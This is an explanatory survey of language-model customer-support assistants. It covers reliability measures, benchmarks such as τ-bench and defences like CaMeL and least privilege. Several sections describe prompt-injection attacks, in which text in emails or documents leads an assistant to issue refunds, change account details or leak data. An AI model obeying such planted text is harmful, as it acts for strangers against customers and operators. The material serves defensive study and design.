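# Language-model assistants in everyday use: reliability, security and user trust

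## How language-model assistants are built and what it means to trust one

A language-model assistant is a product in which a language model talks with a user. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Researchers call an assistant a dialogue agent when it mainly converses and answers questions. A task-oriented assistant acts on other computer systems to complete a defined job, such as issuing a refund, making a booking or recovering a locked account. Many current products do both.

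Research on these products mainly covers security and user trust. Security researchers study what happens when a company connects a model to customer records, text that outsiders write, and systems that move money or change accounts. Researchers who study trust look at how an assistant's mistakes change what people believe about it and how much they continue to delegate to it.

Generative AI is already very widely used. OpenAI reported that its products had more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers by September 2026 (Friar, 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*). In February and March 2026, a European Commission survey covered 26,494 people across all 27 EU member states (MaltaToday, *Malta has EU’s highest use of generative AI*), and around 40% reported using generative AI tools at least weekly (HTN, *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at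 least weekly*). Official statistics for the year before show lower use, with a third of people surveyed having used such tools in the previous three months (Eurostat, 2026, *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*). The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between them does not reliably measure a year's growth.

Results in customer service are more mixed. Airbnb's assistant resolved about 40% of the problems that users reported in the third quarter of 2026 without staff, up from a third in the previous quarter, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Airbnb accélère sa croissance et renforce ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026). Yet the 3,566 customers whom the research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed in February and March were about three times more likely to take a service problem to an outside AI tool than to the company's own chatbot, and use of company chatbots had not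 changed measurably since 2022. Of the customers who used generative AI, 58% had let it complete a task for them. The 199 service managers whom Gartner surveyed in April and May still rated live chat and phone as their most valuable channels, but expected generative AI chatbots to become the most valuable within two years.

### The parts of an assistant

An imaginary online shop has a support assistant that reads customers' chats, staff notes on orders, the shop's help pages and incoming emails. It can look up orders, issue refunds, change a customer's contact details and send messages. In this example, a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

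Before the customer types anything, the operator (the company that runs the assistant, here the shop) has given the model written standing instructions. These cover its tone, the returns policy and which requests to refuse. Some operators write their procedures more formally. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark for customer-support assistants, sets out each stage of a procedure as a description, a list of steps and a list of tools, and each tool can have a condition for its use. The shop might let the model use a refund tool only if the order arrived within the last 30 days.

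The customer's message comes next. It may be vague, misspelt or angry, and it may contain several requests or come with a photograph or a forwarded email.

Help pages and records usually hold far more text than a question needs, so most assistants search them and give the model only the passages that seem relevant. Engineers call this retrieval. For the kettle, the software might fetch the page on damaged goods and the staff notes on the order. Real systems use a similar mixture. For example, the assistant in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) uses the reason for the contact, service specialists' internal notes, the conversation transcript and a knowledge base.

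Memory is a separate part because the model by itself keeps nothing from one request to the next. Within a conversation, the software resends the earlier messages with each request. Some products also save notes between conversations, so the shop's assistant might have a record that this customer reported a broken lamp in March.

The software joins all of this material into one long text, called the context, and passes it to the model, which produces a continuation. Attackers can exploit this design because the operator's instructions and a stranger's email are both part of the same text.

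The continuation may be a reply to the customer or a tool call. A tool is a function outside the model, such as an order lookup or an email sender. The model outputs the function's name and the values to use, ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model then generates another continuation. In the kettle case, the model might first request the order record, which shows that the parcel came four days ago, and then request a refund of the purchase price.

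*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a working assistant of this kind, which the company T-Tech built to answer questions about a referral programme where existing customers earn bonuses by inviting friends. Its standing context holds service instructions, the programme's rules and an index of help documents. It has seven tools for searching the documents and looking up a customer's applications and offers. The surrounding software rejects badly formed tool calls, as well as a third identical call, so that the model cannot keep repeating the same one. Because all seven tools are read-only, T-Tech's assistant can misinform a customer but cannot pay money to the wrong account, which the shop's assistant could do.

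The last part is the handover to a person. T-Tech's model can end its turn with an answer, a clarifying question or a transfer to a human operator. In the Gartner survey, 87% of customers called it essential that a company using generative AI offer a way to reach a human. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, calls in its ethics statement for explicit safeguards around the handover, logs that auditors can examine, and human review of automated decisions that seriously affect a customer. Some companies put a person between the assistant and the customer from the start. The assistant in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* never writes to customers. It drafts step-by-step guidance for a specialist and includes word-for-word evidence from the knowledge base so that the specialist can check the guidance.

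### The scripted assistants that came before

Older chatbots worked from a script. Designers listed the things a customer might want, called intents, such as "track an order" or "return an item". A classifier, a small program trained on sample sentences, matched each message to one intent. Every intent had slots to fill, such as an order number and a reason for the return, and the bot asked for each missing value in turn. It then sent a prewritten reply or carried out a fixed action.

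Such a bot would probably have failed on a message like "the kettle's cracked and I'm away from Friday, can my neighbour hand it over?", since no designer had foreseen a neighbour. A language model can usually handle the message as written, but the operator can no longer check every possible behaviour before launch. Someone at the shop could read every reply in a script and list every action the bot might take, whereas a language model has too many possible replies to list and, where it has tools, too many orders and combinations in which it might call them.

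A language-model assistant can be more accurate than a scripted one. T-Tech replaced a procedural bot with a language-model assistant and compared the two in a randomised test over eight days, with about 17,500 conversations on each side. The share of conversations closed without a human operator was 63.3% for the procedural bot and 80.8% for the new assistant. Because a closed conversation is not always a solved problem, Stoianov and colleagues also measured the share of customers who came back within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Professional assessors found at least one error in 25.9% of the procedural bot's conversations that they reviewed and in 9.3% of the new assistant's.

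A prewritten reply can be correct but not answer the question, which may account for much of the old bot's error rate. Assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of the conversation segments they reviewed from the language-model assistant, but the published results give no such figure for the old bot. The test therefore shows that the new assistant erred less often, but not whether the two systems' worst mistakes were equally bad.

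### Reliability, attack surface, prompt injection and hallucination

Average accuracy is the share of tasks that an assistant gets right. Reliability is the narrower property of doing the job correctly every time and under varied conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering and divide it into four dimensions:

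- consistency: whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way
- robustness: whether performance holds up when a tool fails or a customer rephrases the request
- predictability: whether the system's stated confidence matches its results
- safety: how severe the consequences are when it does fail

Two assistants can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. Suppose two versions of the shop's assistant each face ten kinds of refund request. Version A succeeds nine times in ten on every kind, while version B always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, say refunds on gift cards. Both are 90% accurate. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcomes by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the success rate on that task, and averaging over the tasks. Version A scores 0.64 and version B scores 1. A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that an assistant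 succeeds at the same task in all of *k* separate attempts. If eight attempts are independent, version A's pass^k is 43% on every kind, while version B's averages 90% over the ten kinds.

The shop can tolerate version B because it can send every gift-card request to a person, but it has no such remedy for version A. However, an assistant that failed every task would also score 1 for consistency, so the measure only makes sense alongside the accuracy figure.

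Another reason to treat severity separately is that, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the failures of AI agents are heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the one case in a hundred that does serious damage. For the shop, a misspelt street name and a refund to a stranger would count as equal failures in a single percentage.

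Their measures cover ordinary variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attack. In security, a system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in or get something out. For the shop's assistant, it includes the chat window, the email inbox, any help page or order note that an outsider can influence, and every tool that reveals or changes something.

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the writer had no right to instruct the model. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the attack by its aim of making an agent carry out an unauthorised task. The injection is direct if the text is in the user's own message and indirect if it is in other material the assistant reads. For example, an email to the shop can contain text that leads the assistant to change another customer's contact details, and that customer may never have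 typed anything unusual.

A hallucination is a false statement that the model produces as if it were fact, and it can occur without an attacker. The shop's assistant hallucinates if it gives the return period as 60 days when the policy sets it at 30.

A hallucination rate means little without the counting rule, the questions and the exact version of the system. T-Tech's researchers had another language model flag any answer that contained an unsupported assertion, contradicted or distorted the evidence, or broke a response rule, so their count includes some true statements. They also checked the replies of human operators and found that about a quarter of the factual claims could not be fully verified from the assistant's own sources, often because the operators could see customer records that the assistant could not. An assistant trained to imitate those replies may state things it has no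 basis for, and sometimes it will be right by luck. Under the researchers' strict rule, 8.6% of the finished assistant's text answers contained a hallucination, on a set of conversations that the old bot had failed to handle alone. The rate for the same underlying model before the special training was 68.6%.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that the assistant will do what they need when they cannot fully check it. A customer trusts the shop's assistant if she believes its message that the refund is on its way. Reliance is acting on the assistant's output or leaving a task to it. She relies on the assistant if she throws the broken kettle away because of that message.

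People's use of an assistant often reflects how much they trust it, but not always. A customer may use an assistant they distrust because the phone line is closed, or trust the assistant but still call the shop out of habit. A study that records only how often people use an assistant therefore cannot measure how much they trust it.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the assistant is, and it can vary by topic. If a shop's assistant is nearly always right about delivery dates but often wrong about exceptions to the returns policy, a customer with calibrated trust accepts the date and asks for written confirmation of the exception.

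Trust can be too high. The customer sees "your refund has been issued", does not check her bank statement, and finds out after the return period has ended that no refund was made. Researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts wrong output that they could have checked. Trust can also be too low. A customer who once got a wrong delivery date may spend forty minutes on hold to ask something the assistant would have answered correctly in seconds. Excessive trust tends to cause occasional large losses, while needless distrust wastes a little time on many occasions and seldom leads to a complaint, so a company that looks only at complaints will probably miss it.

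Personal experience is a weak guide to how much to trust an assistant. If an assistant errs in 5% of conversations, a customer who has had ten conversations with it has about a 60% chance of never having encountered an error. She might understandably trust it completely, but that would be too much trust. A customer who encountered an error in the first conversation would probably judge the same assistant too harshly.

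An assistant could help by signalling how sure it is, if the signal is accurate. Rabanser and colleagues call a system calibrated when its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They note that poor calibration leads users to trust too much or to defer needlessly. Even a well-calibrated assistant does not guarantee calibrated trust, which is a property of the user, because people may ignore or misread the stated confidence. After an error, the assistant or the company may attempt trust repair with an apology, an explanation or a correction. If the shop's assistant apologises but keeps making the same mistake, regaining the customer's trust would leave the customer worse off.

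### Kinds of evidence

In an argument from design, researchers examine the parts of an assistant and work out what an outsider could reach through them. They can show that an incoming email could trigger a refund, for example, but not how often anyone will exploit this. To measure frequencies, researchers run controlled tests, giving assistants set tasks or subjecting them to set attacks and counting the results. Such tests allow fair comparison between systems, though the rates apply only to the tasks and attacks the researchers chose.

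Security researchers also examine products already in use. Finding a flaw in one proves that the weakness got past a real company's defences. These findings don't show how common such flaws are, because researchers choose where to look and companies do not publish everything. Auditors ask public assistants questions and check the answers against known facts, which shows how often people asking those questions at that date would have got a wrong answer. Court rulings and incident records show who lost what and who had to pay, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common harm is, because most small losses never reach a court or a newspaper.

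Experiments can test whether an error causes people to trust an assistant less. Researchers show a mistake to some participants but not others, then compare what the two groups believe and do. These experiments usually have artificial settings and low stakes. Surveys reach far more people and can track opinion over years, but they rely on what respondents say about their trust and habits. Someone who says they always check an assistant's answers may not do so when busy.

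## Why connecting an assistant to data and tools gives attackers more ways in

A language model receives its instructions and the material it must work on in a single text, called the context. Nothing in that text enforces which part has authority over the rest, so anyone who can write into the material may influence what the assistant does. If a shop's assistant can issue refunds, a stranger who sends it an email has some chance of triggering a refund.

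*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone other than the user plants instructions in material the assistant reads. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The attacks worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications the researchers built on GPT-4. The researchers also listed what an attacker might gain, including stolen data, fraud, falsified summaries and text that spreads from one mailbox to the next. Those products have since changed, but most assistants still mix instructions with the material they read, as the paper described.

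### Why the model cannot enforce the boundary

Older software had a similar problem, and engineers solved it. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can slip in commands of their own, an attack called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection in 2022.

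David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two attacks is misleading. A database handles commands and stored data differently, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and has no separate category for commands. Developers can put markers around an email, train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, or scan incoming text for suspicious content. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but markers and role labels "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

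*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) defines a hard boundary between commands and data. The label "command" or "data" must come from an authenticated channel, not from a judgement about what the text says. Trusted software must be able to check the label before anything runs, and an attacker must not be able to change it. Nothing labelled "data" may start an operation reserved for commands. A model that has learned to recognise suspicious emails does not meet this definition, however accurate it is, because it judges by content.

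Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a mathematical version of the argument. Suppose an observer sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether the text came from the operator or an outsider, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method of guessing can achieve is

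*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of text differ in their representations. It is 0 if they have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible guess is still wrong 1% of the time, and the error reaches zero only if there is no overlap at all.

Some overlap is certain for single words, because a word such as "refund" has the same initial representation in the returns policy and in an email. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the richer representations a model computes from context also overlap. They also argue that finite training cannot guarantee the right behaviour for every wording of a request, because the possible wordings are endless. They conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared text pipeline can perfectly prevent prompt injection.

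That conclusion is about guarantees, so it applies equally to a model that an attacker fools half the time and to one that an attacker fools once in a million attempts. The theorem does not cover some designs, such as systems in which software outside the model decides whether to allow a tool call.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using access rights that the person lacks. A stranger cannot log in to a shop's payment system, but the shop's assistant can, and the stranger can write to the assistant. If the trick works, the payment system receives a valid request from an authorized program, and nothing unusual appears in its records.

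Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks designers can only reduce the risk and its consequences. He recommends that a model processing someone's text have no more privileges than that person, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the shop's assistant could answer a question in a stranger's email but could not look up another customer's order while handling that email.

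*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together expose an assistant to data theft: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send data out. The shop's assistant has all three, since it reads order records and outsiders' emails and can send messages. Even if a company removes the message tool, data may still get out through a link the assistant displays or an image loaded from an outside website.

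Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, and Willison considers the ability to send data out usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. Willison welcomed it in June 2026, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, because its restrictions do not depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers in this mode. Its security chief described the setting as a tool for people at elevated risk, who would lose some functions by using it.

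The trifecta only tests for the risk of data theft. A fraudulent refund requires only text from an outsider and a tool that moves money, so the shop could still lose money even if it closed every channel for sending data out.

### Counting the checks

The shop's assistant takes in text from five sources: customers' chats, incoming emails, staff notes on orders, help pages and notes saved from earlier conversations. It can take four actions: look up an order, issue a refund, change contact details and send a message. Text from any source could influence any action, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of source and action. For each pair, the shop has to decide whether the text should be allowed to influence the action and, if not, how to prevent it.

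If the shop adds tracking messages from a delivery company, the number of pairs rises to 24. Each new source adds four pairs, and each new action adds one for every source. A useful feature can therefore create more security work than its developers expect.

The number of pairs shows how many checks are needed, not how likely an attack is, and some pairs matter far more than others. Combining the help pages with order lookup is a minor worry, because only staff can edit the pages and looking up an order changes nothing. Combining email with the ability to change contact details is more serious, because anyone can send an email, and a person who gets a customer's details changed may receive everything the shop later sends to that customer.

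Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, make a similar distinction for a furniture retailer's chatbot. They consider the company's own knowledge base low-risk if it contains no product reviews, partly because the company could probably trace a malicious entry to an employee.

The count can also be too low, because an assistant may copy text from one source to another. Text from a stranger's email could end up in a saved note, which the assistant would read a month later as part of its own records. The shop might check emails carefully but trust the notes, even though both contain the stranger's words.

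The shop can save work by checking the assistant's actions instead of everything it reads. If the payment software refuses every refund that exceeds the purchase price or goes to a different card, the rule holds whatever text the model has read, including text from sources added later. This works for refunds because the software does not need to know who made the request. A rule about the action alone is not enough for a change of contact details, because the same change is correct if the customer wants it and harmful if an impostor does.

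### What the security agencies concluded

In a December 2025 post for the NCSC, David C accepts that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He says that, at worst, an attacker could do as much damage through an assistant as they could with direct access to its tools. He advises designers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do regardless of the model's output. If the remaining risk is too great, a language model may be the wrong choice.

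He also recommends recording failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early failures may give a warning. He fears that companies are repeating the history of SQL injection by adding language models to most of their applications. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

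*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) warns that every component of an AI agent widens the attack surface, including its tools, memory and outside data sources. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released the guidance on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026).

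In one of its scenarios, which is similar to the shop, a company uses an agent to sort support tickets and retrieve account information, and connects a scheduling component from another supplier. The company gives the component broad access and checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can then use account-management functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. This attack does not need prompt injection. Connecting an assistant to other systems also exposes it to ordinary failures of access control, which a model more resistant to prompt injection would not fix.

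ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. They recommend checking permissions at every request and using separate agents for reading and acting. People, not the agent, must decide in advance which actions need human approval.

The guidance relies on reasoning and invented scenarios, and gives no figures for how often such attacks occur. Each organisation rates its own agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By those criteria, a small refund to the original card might well qualify as low-risk, but changing the email address on an account seems very unlikely to.

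### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Other researchers accept that attackers can fool the model but think a well-designed system can contain the damage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares the model to a program running on an operating system. The operating system treats the program as untrusted and blocks any action it has no permission to take. In an assistant, a component outside the model, called a reference monitor, would check every action the model requests against a written policy. If injected text led the model to request a forbidden refund, the monitor would block it.

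To support this view, the researchers analysed eleven attacks on real AI products and matched each with established security principles that the product had violated. The analysis makes a good case that familiar security methods apply to assistants, but it was done in hindsight and does not show that the products would have remained as useful with those protections in place.

#### Least privilege

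Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. For a shop, the most valuable limit is probably to restrict the assistant to the signed-in customer's account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that their furniture retailer either ask for the customer's credentials before an action such as a return, or block access to other customers' data for the whole session. A dishonest customer could then reach only her own orders, which she can already manage on the website.

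This protection rarely inconveniences honest customers, because they seldom need to see anyone else's order. It is less effective against third-party text that enters the customer's own session, because the assistant then has permission to act on that customer's account.

#### Confirmation by a person

A shop can also require someone to approve each sensitive action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe requests, and an experiment by Anthropic supports this. The company paid 1,053 developers to work with its coding assistant and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reported in August 2026 that only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of the same actions.

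Anthropic published the figures when it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the check comparing well. The participants may also have been less careful in a study than they would be with their own systems. Even so, a refusal rate this low is strong evidence against relying on people to approve frequent requests. A shop that asked staff to review only large refunds might do better, because each request would be unusual, but the experiment did not test this.

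Who gives the approval also matters. If a stranger's email leads the assistant to propose a change to an account, asking the account holder to confirm it could stop the change, but asking the customer to confirm is useless if the customer is the attacker.

### Separating reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues go beyond permissions and approvals. They argue that once a model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, each of which gives up some flexibility.

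| Design | How it works | What remains possible, or what is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and does not see their results | Customers cannot get help with requests that the designers did not foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Outside text can change what goes into an action, such as the wording of a message |
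| Map-reduce | Separate models each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get itself misclassified, and some tasks do not divide this way |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The second model can return false information |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and other models | Outside text can still change the data that the program handles |
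| Context minimisation | The software removes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a request | Later replies cannot use other details from the message |

For the furniture retailer, they consider the action selector and context minimisation. An action selector could compare each message with a list of permitted requests and carry out only those that match, so no message could make the assistant do anything else. But it would also turn away the customer who wanted a neighbour to hand over the cracked kettle, as the old scripted bot did. A shop that replaced its script to handle such requests would lose much of the benefit of the change.

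#### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, is designed to keep more of that flexibility. It builds on the dual-model design that Willison proposed in 2023 and corrects a weakness in it, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to send a customer the invoice she requested in her last email. In the dual-model design, the planning model receives only the employee's request. Its plan is to find the email, extract the address, fetch the invoice and send it. The second model reads the email and extracts the address. Injected text in the email cannot add a step to the plan, but it can make the second model return the attacker's address. The planning model never receives the address, so it cannot detect the change, and the invoice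 goes to the attacker.

In CaMeL, the planning model writes its steps as a short computer program. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the security policies. In the invoice example, it would find that the address came from an outside email. The policy could allow the message only if the address was already on the customer's file, and otherwise require the employee's approval. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can change a value that the program uses, but it cannot send instructions back to the planning model.

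The guarantee has two parts. The first, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity, requires every tool call to belong to a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text may affect which branch of the plan the program follows, but it cannot add a new branch. The second is a set of policies on data, which protect only against what the people who wrote them thought to forbid. Neither part ensures that a summary is true or that a permitted message is honestly worded.

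#### How many tasks the assistant still completes

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, which a coordinating agent divided among specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The loss occurs partly because the planning model must write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it. To get reasonable results, the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format.

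They ran these tests without data policies, so the loss comes from fixing the plan in advance and does not include any further loss from blocked actions or requests for approval. They also found that CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically extend to several agents that pass work to one another, because one agent's untrusted data can become another's instructions. Their extended version keeps untrusted data separate from instructions between agents as well. It stopped every attack in their tests and lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

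In the tests for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the CaMeL system blocked every attack with its policies switched on, but it completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, almost all injections in one category succeeded against one of the models. Peters-Gill and colleagues had seen very few successful attacks without policies, so the choice of attacks evidently makes a large difference, possibly because some attacks need a new action while others only need false data in an action that the plan already allows. The same paper reports near-perfect security for another system, Randori, with no loss of completed tasks, which suggests that this kind of protection does not have to reduce task completion so sharply.

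Such controls can also lose their benefit if they are adapted poorly. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and another system, Progent, on five models, after adapting both to agents that work through a computer's command line. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also lowered task performance by 64–75% in relative terms on three of the four models measured. The paper limits these conclusions to its own adaptations. A company buying an assistant therefore needs to know which actions the product's controls cover and how it performs with them switched on, not just whether it uses a CaMeL-like design.

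### Where each argument stops

Models may become very hard to fool, and this would not contradict the argument from design or the theorem of Pant and colleagues. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with the automatic check on, though Willison wanted more independent confirmation.

Attackers can keep trying because emails cost almost nothing to send. If each email independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker who sends a thousand has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate therefore protects a shop only if something also limits the number of attempts or the loss from each success.

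Protective design depends on a good policy. A reference monitor can enforce the shop's rules perfectly and still allow a harmful action that the rules failed to forbid. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, verifying that a policy matches what users and operators intend is still an open research problem. This is hardest for general-purpose assistants, whose tasks change with every request. A phone app has a narrower purpose, so its developer can decide in advance which permissions it needs.

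A refund assistant is more like the phone app, because the shop knows which few actions the assistant will take and can write most of the rules before launch. Protective design is therefore much more convincing for it than for a personal assistant that reads all of someone's email and does whatever they ask. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

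Some tasks require the assistant to act on outside text. *The LLMbda Calculus* discusses a user who asks an assistant to make a payment according to a document. If an attacker has altered the document, an assistant that follows it is still doing what the user asked. The paper finds that four independently developed defences left much the same few cases unsolved, and treats this as a limit of tracking where data comes from. Such tracking can show that an invoice arrived by email, but not that the sender is owed the money.

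CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy. That makes sense for an employee using an office assistant, but the shop's assistant serves the public, and any customer might be an attacker. The shop therefore still needs permissions tied to the customer's account, however well the assistant separates reading from acting.

Those permissions work for refunds because the customer can sign in first, but someone asking to recover an account usually can't. Under David C's recommended rule, the assistant should have only a stranger's privileges in that conversation, which would not include changing the account. Proof of identity has to come from outside the conversation, such as through a code sent to the phone number already on file. The assistant must not have any tool that can change that number before the code is sent.

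## Controlled tests of how reliable assistants are

Permissions limit the damage an attacker can do through an assistant, but the assistant can still make mistakes on its own. A shop's assistant can refund the wrong item even when the customer is honest and the conversation contains no injected text. To measure how often this happens, researchers have assistants help simulated customers with set problems in a mock version of a company's systems, where mistakes do no real harm.

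### A simulated customer and a checked database

The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service assistants. It uses an imaginary online shop and airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In the shop, the assistant gets a policy document and 15 tools, seven of which can change records, and faces 115 tasks. The airline has 50 tasks and harder rules. Baggage allowances, for example, depend on cabin class and membership tier.

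A second language model plays the customer, following a written brief that the assistant cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for their cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose.

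When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one outcome that the policy and the brief allow. In this example, the assistant passes if the only change is the return of the bottle, with a refund to the right card, and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can take any course, and nobody has to judge its quality.

An assistant can pass even if it broke the policy. It might have issued the return without asking the customer to confirm, which the policy forbids, and the database would look the same as if it had asked. Failing an assistant is fair only if the task has one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for ambiguous briefs.

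In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Current models do much better, but researchers still use the same method.

### Succeeding on every attempt

Programmers often rate models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works, since they can test several attempts and keep one that passes. A customer gets only one attempt, good or bad. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, which requires all *k* attempts to succeed, and averaged it over the tasks. If an assistant tries a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

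C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes.

Suppose an assistant attempts two tasks eight times each, solving the first every time and the second four times. Its pass^1 is its average success rate, 0.75. For pass^4, the first task scores 1. The second task's eight attempts form 70 possible groups of four, only one of which is all successes, so that task scores 1/70, or about 0.014. The assistant's pass^4 is the average of the two scores, about 0.51.

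All the failures are on one task, and the assistant succeeds every time on the other. Raising the average success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32, which is too low because it assumes the assistant succeeds three times in four on each task. For the same average success rate, pass^k is higher when the failures are concentrated in a few tasks. The same 16 attempts give a pass@4 of 0.99, so it matters a great deal which measure a company quotes.

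GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks, meaning its chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of solving every task on each attempt, the figure would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and failed others often.

The ranking of models can also change when every attempt has to succeed. On CAR-bench, another test of agents, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.68 on single attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.67. When all three attempts had to succeed, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.58 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.53.

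Repeated attempts use the same brief and database, so only the two models' wording can vary. A high pass^k therefore shows that random variation in the conversation rarely makes the assistant fail. It doesn't measure how well the assistant serves customers whose circumstances differ from those in the brief.

### Customers who act, bank documents and telephone calls

In the original test, the customer can only talk. τ² added a telephone company whose customers can also act, for example by changing a setting on their phone. Barres, one of its developers, dates it to June 2025. The assistant has to guide the customer through each step and find out whether it worked. The leading models complete almost all of these tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%.

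Airline tasks remain harder. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 had the highest score in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* runs, at 80.0%. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to the companies that host models and uses the test mainly to compare those hosts, so the top-scoring model isn't necessarily the strongest available.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, from March 2026, added banking and voice. In the banking tasks, the assistant has to search 698 documents covering 21 product categories, and it learns of some tools only from those documents. When a customer disputes a payment, for instance, the assistant may have to look up the rules, block her card, register the dispute and provisionally credit her account, all in the right order. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks.

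When Sierra supplied exactly the documents each task required, the success rate rose only to 40%, so perfect search would have prevented about a fifth of the failures. In the rest, the assistant had the right documents but misread them, drew the wrong conclusion or carried out the steps incorrectly.

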